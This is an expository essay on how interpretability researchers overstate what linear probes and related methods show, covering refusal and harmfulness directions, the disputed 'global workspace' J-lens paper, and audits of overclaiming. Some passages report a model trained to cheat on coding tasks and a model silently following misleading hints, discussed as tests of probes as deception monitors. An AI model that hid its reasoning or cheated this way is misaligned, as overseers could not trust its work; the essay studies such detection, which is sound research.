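# Overclaiming and Relabelling of Probing Results in Interpretability Research

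## What does a probe measure?

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, passes them through a stack of layers, and computes the next word from the last layer's output. To learn what happens in between, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers from one point inside the model and predicts some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request is harmful. Probing is a technique in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces probing to two studies from 2015, perhaps the earliest, that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from the vectors for single words.

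Probes matter for AI safety because a model's outputs can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety measures aimed at behaviour fail against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under test while pursuing something else. Reading the model's internal state might reveal what the output conceals, and it takes little extra compute because the model produces those internal values anyway. The interpretation of a probe's success can therefore matter a good deal, since a company will act differently if it thinks the probe detects lies than if it thinks the probe once separated two lists of sentences.

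### From text to a score

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using information from earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation, written *h* below. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, *h* has 4,096 entries. A probe's builder has to pick a layer and a position, and results can differ a lot depending on the choice.

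The probe also needs labelled examples. Take refusal, where a chat model declines a request. A researcher might collect several hundred harmful requests that the model refuses and several hundred harmless ones that it answers, run the model on all of them, and record *h* each time. The model itself stays fixed throughout. A linear probe then computes

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

which means multiplying each entry of *h* by its own weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant *b*. A positive score counts as "refusal", a negative one as "no refusal". The weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and *b* sets where along that direction the boundary falls.

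Researchers mostly find *w* in one of two ways. Logistic regression turns the score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), and adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The difference of class means needs no optimisation. It is the mean activation of the refused requests minus the mean activation of the answered ones. This gives *w* but not *b*, which sets the boundary and has to be found separately. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) describes fitting *b* by logistic regression with *w* held fixed.

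The two methods often give nearly the same direction, but not always. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the cosine similarity between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) averaged 0.99 for compassion in a Llama model and 0.80 for honesty in a Qwen model, where the two classes overlapped more. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain one way the directions can differ. If a model encodes truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not perpendicular, logistic regression tilts *w* away from the truth direction to cancel the unrelated feature's interference, which improves classification.

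The tilt can greatly change how a direction affects the model, with little effect on the probe's accuracy. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, logistic-regression and difference-of-means probes classified statements about Spanish vocabulary about equally well. But when they added directions learned from statements about cities to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression direction moved the model's true-or-false answers on false statements 13% of the way towards its answers on true ones, while the difference-of-means direction moved them 77% of the way.

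### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the probe's decision boundary, preferably measured on examples not used in training. AUROC depends only on how the probe's scores rank the examples, not on where the boundary lies. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, the probe tends to score negatives above positives.

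A probe can have a very high AUROC but poor accuracy. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic-regression probes on eight chat models to separate 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones. They then applied the frozen probes to 138 versions of those models that had been fine-tuned on benign data. Such fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and in 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with the harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

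One of the positions probed was the last token of the chat template, the formatting that hands the turn to the assistant. AUROC there never fell below 0.981. But with its original decision boundary, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened and flagged no harmless ones, which gives an accuracy of roughly 80% on equal numbers of each. The harmful requests had shifted towards the harmless side but mostly still scored higher than the harmless ones, so a new boundary would still separate them. AUROC alone would therefore make the probe look nearly perfect, even if it was deployed with the old boundary and missed many harmful requests.

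### Three claims about refusal

What can we conclude if a probe predicts refusal with 99% accuracy? *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example to distinguish three kinds of claim. The scheme comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder", which ranks causal questions by the evidence each requires.

**Association.** The activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse. In symbols, p(*y* | *h*) ≠ p(*y*), where *y* is refusal or compliance. This licenses the statement that refusal is decodable from that layer. According to Joshi and colleagues it does not license "the model represents refusal here", nor that the layer computes refusal. Something earlier in the network might influence both the activation and the refusal, and later layers might never read the information that the probe reads. (Failure is ambiguous as well. A linear probe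 with low accuracy may simply be too weak to extract what is there.)

The study of weakened refusals shows that a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in a model that still complies with most of the harmful ones. At the last token of the request, before the template begins, the frozen probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Cao and colleagues describe a decodable property as a fact about "what the model's states carry, not what the model uses".

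An intervention tests whether changing a model's activations changes its behaviour. Researchers do this by steering, which adds a direction to the activations, or by ablation, which removes one. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-of-means directions for eleven categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Many of the directions were quite different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, but adding any of them made the models refuse more, even when the requests were harmless. Results like these support the claim that editing the activations at this place changes refusal on the prompts tested. They do not justify calling any one direction *the* refusal mechanism, and the fact that all eleven increase refusal is a fairly good reason not to.

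A successful probe does not guarantee a successful intervention, even when the model does use the property in question. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained probes to predict people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations at their names. To test a probe's direction, they took the component of one person's activation along it and swapped in another person's, then checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved to match. The probe with no penalty on large weights fitted the birth years most closely, but swapping along its direction left the error where it would have been with no swap at all. A penalised probe fitted worse, and swapping along its direction roughly halved the error. (They measured fit on the same 8,000 prompts they trained on, so some of the closer fit is presumably noise. That is their explanation too: without a penalty, regression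 puts heavy weight on directions in which the activations hardly vary.)

A **counterfactual** claim is that the output for a particular input would have been different if the activation had been different. Suppose a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusal training) has succeeded, and someone asks whether the model would have refused that prompt if its activations had been changed in a certain way. An average effect over many prompts can't settle this. Steering could raise the refusal rate on a test set from 50% to 90%, and this prompt could still be among the 10% that the model doesn't refuse.

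Researchers can rerun a network on the same input, which they cannot do with a patient in a drug trial. If they fully specify an edit to the network's activations and remove any randomness from the output, they can observe the edit's effect directly. This supports a narrow claim, such as that the edit would have produced a refusal on that run. A claim that names a concept, such as "had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused", is harder to support because someone must decide which change in the activations counts as recognising harm and what else stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that this requires a structural model of the variables inside the network, and they describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice.

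### One accuracy figure, several names

Even someone who claims only an association has to name what the probe decodes. An invented example shows why this is difficult. Each activation has two entries, (truth, likelihood), where likelihood means how probable the text is as ordinary prose. We set *b* to zero and train on a true statement at (1, 1) and a false one at (−1, −1), so the true statement is also the likely one.

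A probe with weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) scores the true statement *w*₁ + *w*₂ and the false one −(*w*₁ + *w*₂). Any weights with a positive sum are therefore perfect in training. Now swap the pairing, so that the true statement is unlikely, at (1, −1), and the false one is likely, at (−1, 1):

| Weights *w* | Training accuracy | Score, true (1, −1) | Score, false (−1, 1) | Accuracy after the swap | AUROC after the swap |
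|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100% | 1 | −1 | 100% | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 100% | −1 | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 100% | 0 | 0 | undecided | 0.5 |

The training result is equally consistent with the probe measuring truth, likelihood or a blend of the two. More data of the same kind would not distinguish them, because truth and likelihood would still vary together. The usual training methods return the blend. The difference of class means is (2, 2), and logistic regression with an ordinary penalty on large weights gives the same direction by symmetry.

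Steering does not show that the name is correct either. Suppose the imaginary model's answers depend only on the truth entry. Adding (1, 1) to an activation would change the answers because it changes that entry. An experimenter could then report causal evidence for a "truth direction", even though the direction represents likelihood as much as truth.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that stated no facts and ended in either a very likely or a less likely token. These likelihood probes accurately classified true and false statements about Spanish vocabulary, because truth and text probability correlate there at *r* = 0.95. They did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially where the correlation is negative, as it is with negated sentences. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false.

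The usual training data for refusal probes has the same ambiguity. If the model refused every harmful request in the set and answered every harmless one, a perfect probe might be tracking harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, looked at harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, but at the end of the chat template they grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

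### Overclaiming and relabelling

Overclaiming means stating a conclusion stronger than the reported method can establish. Joshi and colleagues look for one form of it by comparing the rung of the ladder that the evidence reaches with the rung that the claim needs. A probing study provides evidence of association, but a claim such as "the model uses this feature to decide" needs evidence from intervention. This comparison would miss another form, which appears in the toy example. Calling the (1, 1) direction a truth detector makes no causal claim, but it picks one name when the data fit several.

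Relabelling means giving a new name to an existing measurement, or to one rebuilt from it, and is justified only if new evidence supports the new name. Work on the refusal direction includes both an unjustified and a justified case. According to an online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, other researchers had often assumed that the refusal direction represented harmfulness and had used similarity to it to predict harmful content. The mismatched cases count against that assumption. Zhao and colleagues applied the name "harmfulness" to a different direction, taken from the end of the request, and tested that name by asking the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

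The older name, "refusal", also needs care. The researchers counted "No" answers as refusals in this test. A reader of the online summary objected that a model that answers "No" to a question has not declined to answer it. One of the researchers replied that "refusal" was "mainly a functional description" of a direction that brings out refusal-like tokens, and that the direction might capture something shallower than declining to answer.

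## How does a probe result acquire a stronger name?

A probing result usually acquires a bolder description through small rewordings, each of which sounds like a paraphrase. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) is a convenient example because its wording is mostly careful. The researchers had language models steer an agent through small grid mazes, reasoning in text before each move. At many points they cut the reasoning off, forced the model to answer immediately with up, down, left or right, and trained probes to predict that answer from the activation at the cut-off point. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a linear probe reached 80% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the four moves) at the positions their method picked out, compared with 25% for guessing.

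There are at least five ways to describe a result like this:

| Wording | New evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The probe separates these sets of examples | Good accuracy on held-out examples of the same kind |
| The next move is decodable | Checks that the probe tracks the move and not a confound, and that it hasn't just memorised its training data |
| The model represents its next move | Editing what the probe reads changes the move and leaves unrelated behaviour alone |
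| The model knows or believes that left is the way to go | The same internal state shapes other behaviour too, such as explanations and later plans, and changes when the maze changes |
| A detector of the model's beliefs | Error rates in the settings where people will use it, with the decision boundary fixed beforehand |

Dimofte and colleagues claim only that the move is decodable. They also tested one obvious confound, that a probe might succeed by reading direction words the model had just written. When they dropped every position within two tokens of such a word, accuracy still rose where their method predicted it would.

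"Detector" is a slightly different kind of claim from the others, because a detector can be useful even if the model never uses the information the probe picks up. Its builder could therefore reasonably skip the intervention experiments. Leaving out the error rates is harder to justify, since a probe can rank examples almost perfectly and still miss many harmful requests, as Cao and colleagues' probes did.

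A probe result can move down this table to a stronger name without new evidence. The researchers who build a probe may name it after the concept they wanted their data to capture, then drop the qualifications to fit a title or abstract. Later researchers may reuse the data or method under a new name, or cite the finding without its qualifications. Journalists and companies may strengthen the claim further.

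### Names that come with the data

Dimofte and colleagues call the forced answer the model's "local belief". They chose this name when they defined the labels, so it doesn't depend on how the probes performed. But a forced choice produces one of four moves whether or not the model has settled on any of them, and a model interrupted halfway through its reasoning may be guessing. The researchers also added a second label, whether the goal lies to the left or right of the agent, which doesn't depend on the model's output. Even so, someone reading the paper quickly could easily report that probes can decode a model's beliefs.

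Complaints about this habit are much older than language models. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics" in the April 1976 *SIGART Newsletter*. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces a passage in which he says that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding.

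We can do the same exercise with probes by calling the maze probe "probe 7". The results show that probe 7 often predicts which move the model will give when interrupted, but they give us no reason to use the word "belief".

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses "suggestive definitions" to describe technical terms whose everyday meaning implies a claim that nobody has argued for, such as "thought vectors" and the "consciousness prior". Lipton and Steinhardt did not want to ban such language, because it can point to a useful source of inspiration. But they worried that once a suggestive term has a technical meaning, later writers must either keep it and mislead some readers or replace it and confuse others. This explains fairly well why bad names survive after everyone in the field knows about them.

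### Names that change in later papers

Researchers can rename a direction or dataset when they reuse it. Some have treated the refusal direction as a measure of harmfulness, and some have used data built for honesty probes to build deception detectors. A new name can also be an improvement. For example, researchers redescribed probes of a model trained on the board game Othello in terms of "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and ran new experiments to support the change.

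Citation can strengthen a claim even when nobody renames anything. In 2009 the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers about the belief that a protein known from Alzheimer's disease damages muscle in another illness. Authors tended not to cite papers that weakened the belief, and papers without original data repeated it, which made its support look larger. The review *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* quotes Greenberg's phrase "the conversion of hypothesis into fact through citation alone" and describes a similar pattern in research on removing lung tumours that have spread from bowel cancer. In a network built from the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies, an article questioning whether the operation works received only two citations.

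Finding out how much of this happens with probes would require following one finding's wording from paper to paper, not just counting overstated claims in each paper. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced two claims this way, one about food and one about water, through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It then calculated the proportion of citation paths that ended in a document that either made the claim without citing anything or did not make it at all. It isn't clear that anyone has done this for a probing result, so how often hedges disappear from one paper to the next is unknown.

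### The "global workspace" dispute

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, and the title alone started an argument. Global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, describes the brain as many specialised systems that work separately and mostly unconsciously. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible, meaning available for speech and deliberate reasoning, when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to the other systems.

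The method behind the paper, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, is not an ordinary trained probe, and it needs no labelled examples. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at position *t* would change the final layer's activations at that position and later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts:

*J*_ℓ = E[∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

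Multiplying an activation *h* by the matrix *J*_ℓ and applying the model's own output step scores every token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. For any single token the score is, up to a normalising factor, *w*·*h*, as with a linear probe, but *w* comes from the activation's average effect on the model's output rather than from a contrast set.

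This means the researchers don't have to choose labels such as "spider", which come from the model's vocabulary. They still had to name the whole collection, and they defined the "J-space" as the set of points that can be reached by adding a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. In the LessWrong discussion of *A global workspace in language models*, one reader reported that several people seemed confused about the definition, and at least one had assumed that the J-space was a subspace, a separate region of lower dimension. But there are more tokens than dimensions, so the directions may together span the whole activation space.

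The experiments test causal effects as well as association. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, but 6 if the researchers swap the "spider" direction for "ant" partway through. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" while the model reads a Spanish passage changes which language it names and which famous author it picks, but it still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also split the vectors for various concepts into a J-space part, typically 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

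Few people dispute that something important is there. The argument is about whether to call it a global workspace. The paper defines representations as "workspace-like" if they have certain functional properties, but it also refers plainly to "the model's workspace", and one section is headed "The J-space acts as a Global Workspace". Gurnee and colleagues qualify the likeness in the text but not in the title. They write that "we do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture" of the theory, and they point out that the model has no obviously separate input processors and no recurrent loops within a single pass through the network. They are unsure whether it has anything like "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace. They also call their judgement of where the workspace ends and the output layers begin "somewhat post-hoc".

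The machine-learning researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv objected that the experiments do not depend on the neuroscience framing. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), made the more damaging charge that the result is partly circular. The J-lens selects whatever the model is disposed to report, and Hoel argues that the paper's definition of a workspace keeps little beyond properties that naturally come with being reportable. Hoel thinks the sharp division into early, workspace and output layers is one of the few findings that the method did not build in. An early outside analysis of open models did not find that division, although Hoel warns against relying too heavily on that analysis.

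The charge of circularity seems too strong for some of the experiments. The construction of the J-lens doesn't guarantee that the directions for words the model can say will also carry the unspoken middle step of a calculation, or that swapping them will leave the model's Spanish fluent. But avoiding circularity isn't enough to justify the name "global workspace".

Anthropic also invited outside experts to reply. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the global workspace theory of the brain, called the finding "a landmark in consciousness research". They also noted that ignition had not yet been fully demonstrated, that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts while human working memory holds three or four items, and that the model lacked most of the recurrent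 activity that sustains the brain's workspace. Analyses added after their first draft narrowed some of these differences. For example, the 25 or so tokens seem to amount to roughly six coherent ideas.

Butlin and colleagues, who study AI consciousness, accepted the term but split the claim into three of increasing strength. The first is that some representations are privileged, meaning that the model can report and reason with them. The second is that these representations form a single unified stream. The third is that the stream has the structure that global workspace theory describes, in which specialised modules all receive the same broadcast. Butlin and colleagues found strong evidence for the first claim and wanted more evidence for the other two.

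Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated the paper's core findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and was persuaded of the scientific claim that models have a "cognitive space" for intermediate results. Nanda expressed no strong opinion on the philosophical claim that this is analogous to a global workspace, and called it the least interesting of the paper's claims.

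The plainer name, "a privileged set of representations", fits the evidence best, and Shwartz Ziv is right that the experiments would lose nothing under it. The analogy was still of some use. Nanda thought it had made useful predictions about the method, while cautioning that it is easy to read too much into such matches afterwards, and Dehaene and Naccache drew on the theory to propose new tests. That justifies discussing the analogy in the paper, but it is a weaker reason for stating it as a finding in the title.

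### From the paper to the public

Not all later users of the J-lens have adopted the stronger name. Dimofte and colleagues, who use the lens to choose where to probe, describe it as identifying the tokens a model is "poised to verbalize" and don't use the workspace label when they introduce the lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) has a background section called "J-lens and global workspace", but describes the lens as an expectation over anticipated outputs and calls it "approximate and limited in applications".

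The wording gets stronger outside research. In *Finding a Precondition for Consciousness?*, an episode of a law firm's podcast, Forrest and Caravello discuss the "newly discovered" workspace. *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, an essay that rejects the workspace label, warns that people who see only headlines may take the J-space as proof of a global workspace, and then the workspace as proof of consciousness.

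Some of the strengthening happened at Anthropic, whose public post *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the J-space as a way to see "what Claude is thinking but not saying". One LessWrong reader felt that the post oversold the method compared with the paper. The reader noted that the post never mentions the logit lens, an older and simpler technique that captures much of the same structure, according to the paper.

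The post omits a qualification that the paper attaches to one experiment. The researchers told Claude not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept still appeared in the J-lens. The word "damn" also appeared, in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before it was trained as an assistant. In the paper, Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as the model registering its own failure, but they add that it might be a response to the instruction instead. The post reads "Claude also seems to notice when its control fails". It keeps a hedge ("seems") but leaves out the other explanation, which a reader would need in order to doubt the claim.

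In a second experiment, the researchers studied a model that colleagues had trained to cheat on coding tasks. They counted how often words from a fixed list, including "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", appeared among the top ten J-lens tokens as the model began answering ordinary coding requests. The words appeared often in this model and almost never in a baseline. The paper calls this "a representation of deceptive intent". Dehaene and Naccache quote the sentence containing this phrase among observations they read as "clear indicators of access to a covert deliberation space". According to Anthropic's post, the model's "malicious goal was evident in the J-space".

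Going from a word count to an intention is an example of what the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack, writing about brain imaging in 2006, called reverse inference. A researcher sees activity in a region that other studies have linked to some mental process and concludes that the process is taking place. By Bayes' rule, the strength of this inference depends on how often the same activity occurs without the process:

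P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity)

Poldrack tested how well activity in Broca's area, a brain region known for its role in language, indicates that someone is using language. In a database of imaging studies, the region was active in about 19% of comparisons involving language and 8% of the others. If the probability that someone is using language starts at 50%, seeing activity there raises it to only 69%.

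For the cheating model, we need to know how often "fake" and "fraud" appear in models with no intention to deceive. The baseline model's results are reassuring, but it had never read the training documents that describe the cheats. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a version that had read those documents but had not yet gone through the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. The words were already common in that version, so they may partly reflect an association between coding and the cheating the model had read about. A better control would be a model that has read the same documents and reliably doesn't cheat.

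Gurnee and colleagues are more modest about whether the J-lens is a detector. They suggest using it to screen for problems but don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be sufficient. A LessWrong commenter tested it as a detector on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint pointing to a wrong option, and the commenter used the lens to detect when the model had followed the hint without mentioning it. The commenter found the lens good for generating hypotheses, but no better as a detector than counting words in the transcript.

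## How often do papers claim more than their methods show?

The argument over the global workspace concerns a single paper, but two audits from 2026 examined whether interpretability papers routinely claim more than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half were worded more strongly than the methods allowed. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for sections stating the assumptions behind causal claims and reported finding none. Neither audit gives a dependable rate for probing papers, and most of the evidence behind Lin and Liu's result could not have come out differently.

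### Comparing verbs with methods

Joshi and colleagues reviewed papers from 2021 to 2026, taken from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences, their workshops, and preprints. They chose papers to cover the main types of method, so the sample isn't random. Each claim received two scores on the ladder of association, intervention and counterfactual, one for the most the method can establish and one for what the wording asserts.

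| Step on the ladder | Methods that reach it | Wording that asserts it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Linear probes, attention maps | "predicts", "is decodable", "correlates with" |
| Intervention | Ablation, steering | "mediates", "causally affects", "is sufficient for" |
| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

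The gap is the number of steps by which a paper's wording exceeds its method, or zero if it doesn't. If a linear probe predicts some property and the paper says the model "encodes" it, the gap is two, the largest possible. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. If a paper uses ablation to find one and calls it "the circuit" for the task, the gap is one, because "the" suggests that no other circuit could carry it out.

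Of the 186 claims, one was a conceptual argument with no method to score. Of the other 185, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, with a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 63%. The gap was one step for 76 claims and two steps for 23 (12.4% of the total). The rate was similar in abstracts (53.3%) and the rest of the text (52.9%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the cause.

Most of these claims have little bearing on probing, because 150 of the 186 came from interventions. The other 36 rested on observation alone. A two-step gap can only occur when the evidence is observational, so at least 23 of those 36 claims, or 64%, had wording stronger than their method supports. This is about the closest the audit comes to an overclaiming rate for probing, but it is based on very few claims, some of which may concern attention maps or other observational methods.

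Papers that use probes as practical tools did better. The audit grouped papers by their main method and put linear probing under applied work, where the average gap rate was 35% across seven papers. For the 16 papers on discovering circuits it was 64%. Joshi and colleagues single out a 2026 paper by Kramár and colleagues on probes for monitoring models in production, which sticks to phrases such as "probes may be promising" and "probes fail to generalise". Someone reporting whether a monitor works has little need for the word "encodes". (The coders had this paper in front of them as an example of good practice, though, which may have made them kinder to others like it.)

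### Where does "encodes" belong?

The 64% depends heavily on counting "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims, which Joshi and colleagues do not do consistently. In another appendix's discussion of probing, they write that calling a concept encoded requires knowing that the model uses it, and they prescribe an intervention to test this, which puts "encodes" on the middle step. Their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim, the lowest step.

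One probe predicted a model's next move in a maze. If its builders had written "GPT-OSS-20B encodes its next move", the sentence would have received the worst possible score in the audit but passed the checklist.

Joshi and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule, counting a claim as having no gap if the gap rested only on a "the" or a conventional verb. This reclassified 12 claims and lowered the rate to 47.0%. They conclude that between 47% and 54% of claims use inflated language, depending on the coding.

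But there were 23 two-step gaps, and the typical one was a probing result described with the word "encodes". The lenient rule must have left at least 11 of them in place. Removing all 23 would lower the rate to 41%. Reading "encodes" as "is decodable" throughout would presumably lower it further, because the audit also counted a gap when an intervention study used the word.

The treatment of hedges probably matters less. "May encode" received the same score as "encodes", with a lower confidence rating, but the coders' notes flagged an explicit hedge for only three of the 99 claims with a gap. However, the score did not account for qualifications elsewhere in a paper. For example, a claim about "the circuit" in the abstract received the same score even if the discussion said that other circuits might exist.

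### Language models did the coding

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, read the papers, extracted the claims and scored them. The researchers defined the steps of the ladder, reviewed worked examples from five papers, and set up a check of 43 claims from 12 papers against the originals. 84% of the claims needed no correction. Most of the errors were about where in the paper a claim appeared, but in two cases the model had missed an intervention. Missing an intervention makes a paper's method look weaker than it was, and can make the paper appear to overclaim when it doesn't.

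Seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, then scored all 186 claims separately using the same instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.66 for the strength of the method and 0.56 for the strength of the wording. They had decided beforehand to count anything above 0.6 as substantial agreement, so agreement on wording fell short. All seven models gave the same score for wording on only 34.4% of claims. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that even close agreement would have been limited reassurance, because the models were all trained on the field's literature and may share its biases.

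The models also disagreed about the headline figure. DeepSeek V3 found a gap in 34.4% of claims and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Opus 4.5, the source of the original 53.5%, found a gap in only 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt without human oversight. The interval of 44% to 63% reflects only the variation from sampling papers, not the variation between models or setups. The seven models average 51%, so "roughly half" fairly describes their results, but an audit using a different model could have reported a third or two thirds.

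These figures date from February 2026, and there is no sign that anyone has revised them. The preprint's public record lists only one version. Joshi and colleagues also published the paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The conference website has two differently worded abstracts for the paper, and neither includes figures from the audit.

### Looking for assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that papers often report the size of an effect as if it settled a causal question, without stating the assumptions behind the conclusion. They call these identification assumptions, meaning conditions that must be true for the causal conclusion to follow from the data. For example, suppose a researcher uses ablation to remove a property from a model's activations, and the model's behaviour stays the same. Concluding that the model doesn't use the property requires assuming that the ablation removed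 all of it. The model might still hold the same information elsewhere or in a form that the ablation missed.

The first audit covered ten papers, chosen deliberately from four areas of research and coded by one person. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five used a measure such as an ablation effect as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and another three did so in part.

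Two of the ten papers are listed under probing, but neither is an ordinary probing study. One, by Huang and colleagues, intervenes on single neurons to test explanations of what they do. The other, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* by Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), is an example of how much a judgement of overclaiming depends on what counts as disclosure.

Canby and colleagues studied methods that use a probe to edit a property in a model's activations. They tested these methods on BERT, an older language model, with sentences such as "the boy with the keys ... the door", where the model has to fill in the verb. An edit might change the subject from singular to plural. They then used separately trained probes to check whether the subject now read as plural and whether the reading of the other noun's grammatical number ("keys") was unchanged. The methods that changed the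 subject more thoroughly tended to disturb the other noun more, and none was reliable in every layer.

Canby and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers can draw meaningful conclusions about a model's use of a property only if they are confident that the interventions have "fully and precisely carried out the intended transformation". This plainly states an identification assumption, which the paper's experiments test. Lin and Liu nevertheless coded the paper as only partly disclosing and partly testing its assumptions, because it never formally declares them. (They cite it under a different title, so they may have read a version with different wording.) A paper can therefore do most of what Lin and Liu want and still count towards their finding that no paper has a dedicated section for its assumptions.

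### Thirty papers, read as abstracts

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two coders, and reported that none contains a dedicated section "under any rule or coder". But the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They could not have found such a section, because it would be in the main text.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that they coded from abstracts, and they describe the extension as an audit of the part of a paper that readers see first. But they also call the absence of these sections their robust finding, and they count a further check of 20 abstracts as reproducing it exactly. This is overclaiming, because coding abstracts cannot establish whether the full papers contain these sections.

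That leaves the original ten papers. Even if Lin and Liu had picked them at random, there would be about a 6% chance that none had such a section if a quarter of papers in the field did. These sections are probably rare in interpretability research, but the audit adds little to what a regular reader of the field would have guessed.

The extension could in principle provide more evidence about how abstracts use measures of effect, because abstracts include them. Under a strict rule, 19 of the 30 treated such a measure as causal support without stating assumptions, and under a permissive rule 26 did. Lin and Liu advise against treating either number as a precise rate.

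The two coders agreed only moderately on this question, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 (like alpha, kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all, kappa was 0.26. Lin and Liu think this low figure strengthens their case because it suggests that papers don't state their assumptions recognisably. They may be right, but two people would also disagree if they were searching abstracts for something that normally appears in the methods section.

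### Is it only shorthand?

An interpretability researcher could object that "encodes" misleads nobody, because everyone in the field knows it is short for "can be decoded from". Joshi and colleagues accept much of this. They write that researchers often use the word informally this way, and that nobody should cite their gap rate as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy. One of their five worked examples had inflated wording, but several groups have independently replicated its findings.

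There is also evidence that specialists know the difference between what probes show and what papers claim. Barez and colleagues, in their November 2026 review, do not count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability, because it generally gives no actionable understanding of how the model works. Canby and colleagues write that, on the most straightforward reading, researchers say a model is "representing" a property if a probe predicts it accurately, but they immediately object that correlation does not imply causation. A page later, they still use similar shorthand for convenience, treating a probe's output as the degree to which an activation "encodes a belief" about the input.

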